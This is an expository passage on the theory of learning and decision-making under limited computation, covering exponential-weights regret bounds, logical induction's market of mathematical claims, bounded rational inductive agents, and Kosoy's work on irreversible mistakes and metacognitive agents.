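Any policy without randomness has this weakness, because an opponent that knows the policy can make the agent's choice fail, as the lamp's controller did. The exponential weights algorithm therefore chooses at random but favours heuristics with a good record. If L_i is the total loss of heuristic i so far, the agent chooses it with probability

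p_i = e^(−ηL_i) / Σ_j e^(−ηL_j),

where η controls how quickly the agent reacts. With η = √(8 ln N / T), the agent's expected regret is at most

√(T ln N / 2)

for every sequence of losses, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm but can't foresee its random draws.

The proof follows the sum of the weights, W = Σ_j e^(−ηL_j), which starts at N. If the agent's expected loss on a decision is ℓ, another inequality of Hoeffding's shows that W shrinks at least by a factor of e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). When the agent does badly, W therefore falls quickly. But W can never fall below the weight of the best heuristic, which is e^(−ηL_best). Comparing the two after T decisions gives

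regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the stated value of η makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

With 1,000 heuristics and 10,000 decisions, the bound is about 186, or less than 2% per decision. Here η is about 0.074, so each failure reduces a heuristic's weight by about 7%. The agent is about 1,700 times less likely to choose a heuristic than one with 100 fewer failures.

No algorithm can improve much on this. Suppose each of 1,000 heuristics succeeds or fails on each decision by an independent toss of a fair coin. Any agent will then fail 5,000 times on average, while the best heuristic will average only about 4,838 failures, so the agent's expected regret is about 162.

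### Seeing only the result of your own choice

Learning how every heuristic would have done sometimes takes little computation. For example, once tomorrow's temperature is known, an agent can score a thousand forecasts at once. But to learn how a thousand satisfiability solvers would have done on a formula, it has to run them all.

An agent that sees only the result of the heuristic it used can still apply exponential weights if it corrects for the missing results. It divides each loss it sees by the probability with which it chose that heuristic, and records zero for the others. If it had a 1% chance of choosing a heuristic that then lost 1, it records a loss of 100. These records are right on average, but they vary wildly, and the bound on expected regret rises to √(2TN ln N). For 10,000 decisions, the two bounds are:

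| Number of heuristics | Agent sees every result | Agent sees only its own |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 679 |
| 1,000 | 186 | 11,754 |
| 1,000,000 | 263 | 525,652 |

With 1,000 heuristics and 10,000 decisions, the regret bound for an agent that sees only its own results is more than 10,000. The agent can't lose more than 1 per decision, so this bound guarantees nothing. If the agent saw every heuristic's result, the bound would be 2% per decision. An agent that sees only its own results would need 40 million decisions to reach that bound. Later algorithms remove the logarithm from the bound, but the regret still grows with √N, where N is the number of heuristics. An agent that learns only from its own choices should therefore start with a short list of heuristics.

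### What the best single heuristic leaves out

An agent can have low regret and still get poor results, because regret is measured against the best single heuristic. Suppose one heuristic succeeds only on odd-numbered decisions and another only on even-numbered ones. Over 10,000 decisions, each fails 5,000 times, so an agent with no regret could also fail 5,000 times, while a perfect selector would never fail. The comparison also takes the sequence of instances as given, so it leaves out how a mistake changes what the agent faces later.

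An agent can aim for a stronger guarantee by adding selection rules to the comparison class. Suppose it has ten heuristics and can check three yes-or-no features of each instance. There are eight combinations of features, so there are 10^8 rules that assign a heuristic to each combination. The bound for competing with all of them is about 303. The agent can run a separate copy of the algorithm for each combination, with ten weights in each, so it stores 80 weights instead of 10^8.

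The agent can also compete with plans that change heuristic a few times, for example because the source changes. With 1,000 heuristics and at most five changes in 10,000 decisions, there are about 10^36 plans, and the bound is about 643. If the agent tries to compete with all 1,000^10,000 possible sequences of choices, the bound is about 18,600, which again exceeds the number of decisions. No method could make this bound small for every problem, because perfect selection can be as hard as solving the problem.

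The guarantee can also fail when the set of heuristics is infinite rather than finite. Gupta and Roughgarden proved this for greedy rules that look for a high-value set of points in a network, where no two points in the set may be linked. Like the knapsack rules, these rules have one adjustable number ρ, and a modest sample from a fixed source is enough to choose it. But an opponent can build instances on which only rules with ρ in a narrow interval do well, placing each new interval at random inside the previous one. The agent then has almost no chance of picking a good ρ for the next instance, although in hindsight some ρ was good for all of them. The construction needs extremely precise numbers. If small random errors affect the values of the points, a fast algorithm keeps the average regret close to zero.

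### Too many heuristics to track

Exponential weights has a bound that grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of heuristics, but it updates N weights after every decision. Sixty yes-or-no settings give 2^60 heuristics, or about 10^18, which is far too many to update each time.

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, gave the agent a subroutine that instantly finds the best heuristic for any collection of past decisions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this reduced the total time needed for an average regret of ε with N heuristics from about N/ε² to about √N/ε². They also proved that, apart from such factors, even an algorithm with this subroutine cannot guarantee an average regret below 1/2 in fewer than √N steps, which is about a billion steps for 2^60 heuristics.

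If instances came from a fixed source, the number of past instances the same subroutine would need grows only with log N, which is about 60 here in base 2. The heuristic that did best on past instances is then a good choice for the next one. Without a fixed source, it may be the worst choice, as in the example with A and B, so finding it quickly is much less useful.

*Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) points out that Hazan and Koren's lower bound mainly concerns how often the agent must call the subroutine. Avrim Blum had found a different kind of gap in 1990. Under cryptographic assumptions, he constructed a set of prediction rules that a fast method can learn when the instances come from a fixed source, but that no fast method can learn when an opponent chooses their order.

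These lower bounds allow the heuristics' losses to be unrelated to one another. An agent choosing among routes through a city can do better, because the time a route takes is the sum of the times for its streets. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed in 2005 that such an agent can add a little random noise to each street's total past time and take the route with the lowest sum. Its regret stays low even when the number of routes is enormous, and it stores only one number per street. The effects of a satisfiability solver's settings rarely add up this way, because changing one setting can reverse the effect of another.

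## What can be guaranteed over a long run of beliefs and decisions?

Exponential weights keeps an agent's regret low against a fixed list of heuristics if the agent learns the result of each decision before making the next. Mathematical beliefs don't meet these conditions. An agent may have to assign a probability today to a claim that nobody will prove for a century, and it aims to do as well as every fast program, not just a thousand listed heuristics. Decisions are harder still, because the agent sees only the result of the option it takes, and today's choice can change tomorrow's options. Both cases have guarantees, but most apply only in the long run.

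### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for mathematical beliefs that works like a stock market. The standard needs no probability distribution over instances. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the agent sets a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price, so a price of 98 cents represents a probability of 98%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

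Suppose the prices are 90 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", 5 cents for "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and 98 cents for Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, at a net cost of $2.47. These holdings are worth $3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader gains at least 53 cents.

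A trader is a program that writes an order for each day, and it is efficiently computable if it writes its order for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. We value its holdings each day under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far, using only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits an agent's prices if the value of its holdings, across all days and all these assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices.

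For example, an agent that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents fails this test. A trader can buy one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has $4.50 at risk on day 9 and gains 50 cents a day forever from day 10 on.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B has a proof. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 once the theorem is proved. A trader that can repeat this purchase exploits the market.

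Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used a similar test to defend ordinary probability theory. They argued that an agent's probabilities are irrational if someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the test by considering only the bets that a fast program can find. Their comparison class is the set of efficiently computable traders, and the permitted loss is any finite amount of money, which can differ between traders.

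### Setting the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm has three parts.

The first part is given a single trader's strategy and tries to set prices at which that trader has almost nothing to gain. Such prices may not exist if the trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling. For example, suppose a trader buys the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents, and sells it otherwise. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader profits by buying. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and the trader profits by selling.

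The definition of a trader therefore requires its orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that goes from buying to selling as the price rises must pass through a price at which it does neither. To handle many sentences at once, the proof uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, keeping prices between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so its total gain stays below $1 however many days pass.

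The second part gives a trader a budget and shrinks any order that could push the trader's losses past it. If a trader with a budget of $10 might already have lost $8, an order that could lose another $4 shrinks by half.

The third part combines all efficiently computable traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day. It multiplies the orders of trader number k, with a budget of b dollars, by 2^(−k−b), so the combined losses can never exceed $2. If any trader could exploit the market, it could also do so with some finite budget. A fixed fraction of its unlimited gain is still unlimited, and the other traders can lose at most $2 combined, so the large trader would exploit the market too. But the first part sets prices at which the large trader gains less than $1 in total, so no efficiently computable trader can exploit them.

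### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

Suppose a fast program prints an endless list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, all of them theorems, although their proofs may be extremely long. If P_n(φ_n) is the price of the nth sentence on day n, a logical inductor satisfies

P_n(φ_n) → 1.

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. The only way to prove it for input n is to run the program, which takes 10^n days, but the sentence "On input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down. For all large enough n, a logical inductor gives the nth such sentence a probability above 99% by day n, long before the run on input n ends.

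The proof describes a trader that would profit if this failed. Whenever the price of the day's sentence is below 90 cents, the trader buys one share, waits for the proof, collects $1 and starts again. It never risks more than 90 cents on a purchase. If the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would gain at least 10 cents infinitely often. The same argument works for any margin smaller than 10 cents.

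Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's work with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust the next one before he could check it. A logical inductor also learns how claims are related. In the example, its probabilities for the outputs 0, 1 and 2 on input n will add up to nearly 1 by day n, even if it can't identify the right output.

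### Giving unpredictable facts their frequencies

Savage's example of a bet on a remote digit of π needs a different result, because the claims "This digit is a 7" are sometimes true and sometimes false. A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so a logical inductor must become nearly certain of it by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a much more remote digit, at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which eventually grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

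A series of sentences counts as pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every selection rule in a large class, a share p of the sentences it selects are true. The rules must be easy to compute, but they may use past prices and give some sentences more weight than others. For any such series, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. So if no such rule helps to predict the digits, the agent will give "This digit is a 7" a probability of about 10% until it has time to compute the digit.

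This is again because traders would profit from any other price. If the price stayed at 15 cents while 10% of the sentences were true, a trader that sold one share of each would collect $15 per hundred sentences and pay out $10. Because the answers arrive late, the trader must also limit how many unsettled shares it has at once to keep its possible losses bounded.

However, correct probabilities can look badly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the claims turn out to be true. Suppose the first sentence says that one remote digit is even, the next 10 all say that a second digit is even, the next 100 that a third is, and so on. An agent that can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But at the end of each group, more than 90% of the sentences so far belong to that group, and these are either all true or all false, so the share of true sentences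 is either above 90% or below 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still gives the sentences probabilities close to 50% if the digits are unpredictable in a suitable sense.

### How long does this take?

A version of the diagonal argument shows that no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time. Let χ_n be the sentence "The price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If the prices took polynomial time, a fast program could compute them and print whichever of χ_n and its negation is true. The printed sentences would all be theorems, so their prices on day n would have to approach $1. If χ_n is true, its price is below 50 cents, which contradicts this. If χ_n is false, its price is at least 50 cents and its negation costs nearly $1, so the two together cost about $1.50 or more. Exactly one of them pays $1, so a trader could profit by selling both.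 The agent must therefore have more time than the traders it competes with. It will price χ_n so close to 50 cents that the traders lack the precision to exploit the paradox.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is far slower than this requires because it finds its prices by brute force. If the traders' orders involve 20 sentences and the search tries only whole cents, there are about 10^40 possible price lists, and the search may have to check each against a million combinations of truth values. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because the permitted gain on day 10 is less than a tenth of a cent.

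The theorem about patterns guarantees that for every margin ε there is a day N after which the prices are within ε of the right values, but it doesn't limit how large N can be. An agent could price everything at zero for the first 10^100 days and still be a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. No finite record of prices can therefore show that an agent isn't a logical inductor. By contrast, the regret bound for exponential weights has a definite value after 10,000 decisions.

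Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a single computable method can eventually learn every pattern that a fast program can express, without knowing in advance which patterns exist. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks.

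### Why acting is harder than believing

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. An agent could use one to calculate the expected reward of each option, then take the option with the highest. The problem is that the agent may get evidence about an option only by taking it, whereas proofs arrive whatever the agent believes.

Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 each day and starts out believing that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, so it takes the $5 every day. A trader can't profit by betting against this belief, because a bet on what happens "if the agent takes the $10" never pays out. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, note that decisions based on a logical inductor's probabilities fail because of such "what if" claims. Making some choices at random would solve the problem, but they don't think a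 theory of rational choice should require it.

They also reject regret as the standard, because what an untaken option would have paid may depend on the agent. In one example, the first option pays 0.5 for certain, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program takes the first option on this problem and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that takes the first option gets 0.5 but could apparently have had 1, and an agent that takes the second gets 0 but could have had 0.5. Any program that makes no random choices therefore has a regret of 0.5 in every round.

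If the environment responds to the agent's probabilities, low regret can even be harmful. Suppose an agent takes the first of two options with probability p. The first option gives a reward of 0.25 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes the second option has no regret but gets only 0.25, while one that always takes the first gets 0.75 with a regret of 0.25.

### Testing hypotheses by their promises

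Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define rewards only for the options that the agent takes. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The comparison class consists of hypotheses. In each round a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. An agent is a bounded rational inductive agent for a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

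- Its estimates are not too high on average. After T rounds, the sum of its estimates minus the sum of its rewards, divided by T, has a long-run limit of at most zero.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. A test is a round in which the agent takes the option that the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of its rewards minus its promises over all its tests, and in the rounds where the agent rejects it, this record must fall without limit.

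Under the second condition, the agent must test such a hypothesis infinitely often, because finitely many tests can't make the record fall without limit. The agent doesn't have to test hypotheses that promise less than its own estimate.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with distant digits of π. In round t, the agent can take a known reward x_t or bet on the binary digit of π at position 2^t, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 if it is 0. If fast methods can't predict the digits, the sensible policy is to bet when x_t is below 0.5 and take the known reward when it is above 0.5. Two hypotheses are enough to bring the agent close to this policy:

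1. One hypothesis always recommends the known reward and promises exactly x_t. It keeps its promise every time, so its record is always zero. The agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some round on its estimate must be at least x_t.
2. The other always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits in its tests are unpredictable, it earns 0.5 on average, and its record rises by about 0.01 per test. From some round on, the agent's estimate must also be at least 0.49.

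The agent's estimate is then at least the larger of x_t and 0.49, and by the first condition it must earn at least this much on average. Suppose x_t alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. Always taking the known reward earns 0.45 on average, and always betting earns 0.5. The sensible policy is to bet only when x_t is 0.3, which earns 0.55. The agent must average at least 0.545. With further hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, its average reward approaches 0.55.

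This argument depends on the digits of π being unpredictable, which nobody has proved. Oesterheld and colleagues say they don't know whether any method can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. The criterion specifies only what the agent must eventually learn, not what it should do in the first such bet.

### An auction among hypotheses

To build an agent that meets both conditions, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero:

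1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its entire account if that is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis on the list so far receives a small allowance. For example, in round t, hypothesis number i could receive 1/(t × i²).

No hypothesis bids more than its account holds, so no account can fall below zero. Together, the accounts hold the total allowance plus the agent's total rewards minus its total estimates. Since this sum can't be negative, the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most the total allowance. With the allowance in Step 4, that is about 24 after a million rounds, or about 0.00002 per round, so the first condition holds.

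For the second condition, suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate. It would have won the auction if it could have bid its full promise, so its account contained less than it promised, and therefore less than 1. The account equals its total allowances so far plus its record. That total grows without limit for every hypothesis, so if a hypothesis's account is below 1 in infinitely many rounds, its record must fall without limit in those rounds.

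The allowances make the auction slow. Suppose an early hypothesis bids 0.5 in every round, and hypothesis number 10 is better. Number 10 needs more than 0.5 in its account to win, which takes about 5 × 10^22 rounds with the allowance in Step 4. An allowance of 1/(√t × i²) reduces this to about 800 rounds, but raises the permitted overestimate after a million rounds to 0.3% per round. Even then, hypothesis number 1,000,000 needs about 6 × 10^22 rounds. In a list of programs ordered by length, a program of only 20 bits is numbered about a million, so the auction has the same exponential slowdown as universal search.

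The computing time per round is much more reasonable. If each hypothesis takes O(g(t)) steps in round t, the auction can run in O(g(t) × q(t)) steps, where q is any easily computed function that grows to infinity, however slowly. The agent does this by adding hypotheses to the auction very gradually, which may delay good hypotheses even longer.

No such agent can avoid this extra factor except in trivial cases. If the agent took only O(g(t)) steps, one of the hypotheses could compute which option the agent was about to take, recommend a different one and predict the maximum reward of 1. The agent would repeatedly reject this hypothesis without testing it.

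### What these agents earn

The agents in the following results compete with all efficiently computable hypotheses. Suppose that in each round a fast method can find an option and compute a lower bound L_t on its reward. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L_t. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of L_t. The option's reward is always at least that high, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. In the example with a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and an option whose reward depends on the agent's own choice, the agent therefore averages 0.5 and takes the guaranteed reward almost every time.

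A similar result covers options whose rewards are unpredictable but have a known average μ_t. If nothing the agent can compute in time identifies rounds in which the option does better or worse than μ_t, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of μ_t. The result about π is a special case.

Oesterheld and colleagues also study two such agents that play the same game with each other in every round. In an example with invented rewards, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma: whatever the other player does, each does better by defecting. A player that defects gets at least 0.2, so by the result on guaranteed rewards, each agent's long-run average is at least 0.2.

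The agents can do much better than that. For any pattern of play, such as mutual cooperation, that gives each player more than it can guarantee for itself with a fixed move, there are two agents of this kind whose play comes as close to the pattern as we like. The proof constructs agents that cooperate in, say, 90% of rounds and always estimate a reward of 0.5. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other makes the move that is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 then gets only 0.2 in every test, so the tester has grounds to reject it.

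In the usual explanation of cooperation in repeated games, players cooperate now to be treated well later, but these agents consider only the current round's reward. The result shows that they can cooperate, not that they are likely to, because other agents that meet the same conditions end up close to mutual defection. The result also reveals a weakness in the criterion, since an agent may test a hypothesis only when circumstances are bad for it, and then reject it in rounds where following it would have earned the promised reward.

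### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent that considers only the current reward can also do badly when its choices have lasting effects. Kosoy gives an example with two possible environments. In the first, action A leads permanently to a state that gives a reward of −1 every round, and action B leads permanently to one that gives +1. In the second, the results are reversed. The agent has no way to know beforehand which environment it is in.

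If the agent takes A with probability q, its expected regret over T rounds is 2qT in the first environment and 2(1 − q)T in the second. At least one of these is T or more, so no regret bound that grows more slowly than T can hold in both environments. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent lacks information. In some situations an experiment could provide that information, but here the only experiment is the irreversible choice.

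The agent can still choose well on average if it assigns a probability to each environment. If the first has a probability of 90%, B is the better choice, with an expected reward of 0.8 per round. But this guarantees nothing for an agent that is actually in the second environment. Kosoy also points out that finding the plan that does best on average can be intractable when mistakes are irreversible, even with a small number of simple, fully predictable environments.

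Learning can be slow even when no mistake is irreversible, as another of Kosoy's examples shows. An agent at a terminal enters an n-bit password one bit at a time. The right password leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every round the agent stays there. A wrong password returns the agent to the start, and it can try again any number of times.

Without any clues, the agent can only guess. An n-bit password has 2^n possible values, so guessing a 30-bit password takes about 540 million attempts on average, or 16 billion steps. Yet the environment is simple by the usual measures. Its description consists of the password and a short program, and an agent that knew the password could get from any state to any other in about n steps.

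The password game rules out any regret bound that is polynomial in the length of the description and in this travel time, and that grows more slowly than T. After T = 2^(n/2) steps, the agent has almost certainly not found the password, so its regret is nearly T. For large n, this exceeds any bound of the form n^c × T^δ with δ below 1.

Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo avoid the problem by assuming that random actions have a good chance of reaching every state. Kosoy thinks this assumption is too restrictive, and suggests dividing an environment's description into a structured part and a random part, such as the password. Kosoy hopes, but does not prove, that a regret bound could then be exponential only in the length of the random part.

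### Learning by running programs

Kosoy has also proposed metacognitive agents, which use computations to prepare for actions they can't safely try. Such an agent acts on the outside world, but it can also run any program on an internal computer and observe the output. It forms hypotheses about what programs output, just as it forms hypotheses about the world. For example, if it has run many programs of a certain form and all of them printed 0, it might expect the next one to print 0 too.

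This helps with irreversible mistakes because most programs are harmless to run. Suppose the agent has a simulator for its environment, but the best plan is too hard to compute. It can make fatal moves in the simulator and look for a simple rule that separates safe actions from dangerous ones. If it finds one, it can follow that rule in the real world. Otherwise it can try again later, since new observations may make the problem simpler. The method makes planning easier but can't supply missing information. In the example with actions A and B, the agent can't learn which of the two environments is real by running programs.

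Kosoy places the guarantee for these agents between two other standards. The weaker one considers only what the agent can achieve in the outside world without using its computer, so it ignores computations that would improve the agent's decisions. The stronger one requires the agent to do nearly as well as if it already knew the output of every program. This is usually infeasible, and leads to agents like AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable model of an ideal agent. Kosoy's guarantee compares the agent with what a true hypothesis about programs and the world lets it achieve when it has to run programs to learn their outputs.

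A simple game shows the difference. In each round, the agent sees a program that outputs 0 or 1 and gets a reward of 1 if it guesses the output correctly. The agent has time to run 60% of the programs to the end. No fast method can predict the outputs of the others better than it could predict coin tosses.

| Standard | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Without running programs | 0.5 |
| Running programs within the time limit | 0.8 |
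| Knowing every output in advance | 1.0 |

The intermediate guarantee is attractive, but Kosoy has only sketched much of the theory. Kosoy defines the agents and the guarantee, and explains why it differs from the other two standards. For irreversible environments, Kosoy describes a simplified model and says that an efficient learning method probably exists if the hypotheses are small and meet suitable conditions. Kosoy also conjectures, but has not proved, that the facts about programs are inexhaustible, in the sense that any true hypothesis about them has a true refinement that no finite set of observations could produce.

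One possible starting point is Dana Angluin's 1987 method for learning finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. The learner can ask for the machine's output on a chosen input. It can also propose a complete description of the machine and, if the description is wrong, receive a counterexample, an input on which the description fails. Angluin proved that the learner needs only polynomially many questions. A metacognitive agent can answer the first kind of question by running a program. It has no direct way to answer the second, but Kosoy suggests that when a plan earns less than the hypothesis behind it predicted, the result could sometimes serve as the counterexample.

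A more developed part of the theory concerns hypotheses that describe only some features of the world. An agent needs such hypotheses because it can't describe the output of every program, or a world more complex than itself. In 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved general regret bounds for learning with them. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible probability distributions for the results of each decision, and an opponent may choose any distribution from the set in each round. The bounds limit how many decisions the agent needs in order to learn, but not how much computing each decision takes.
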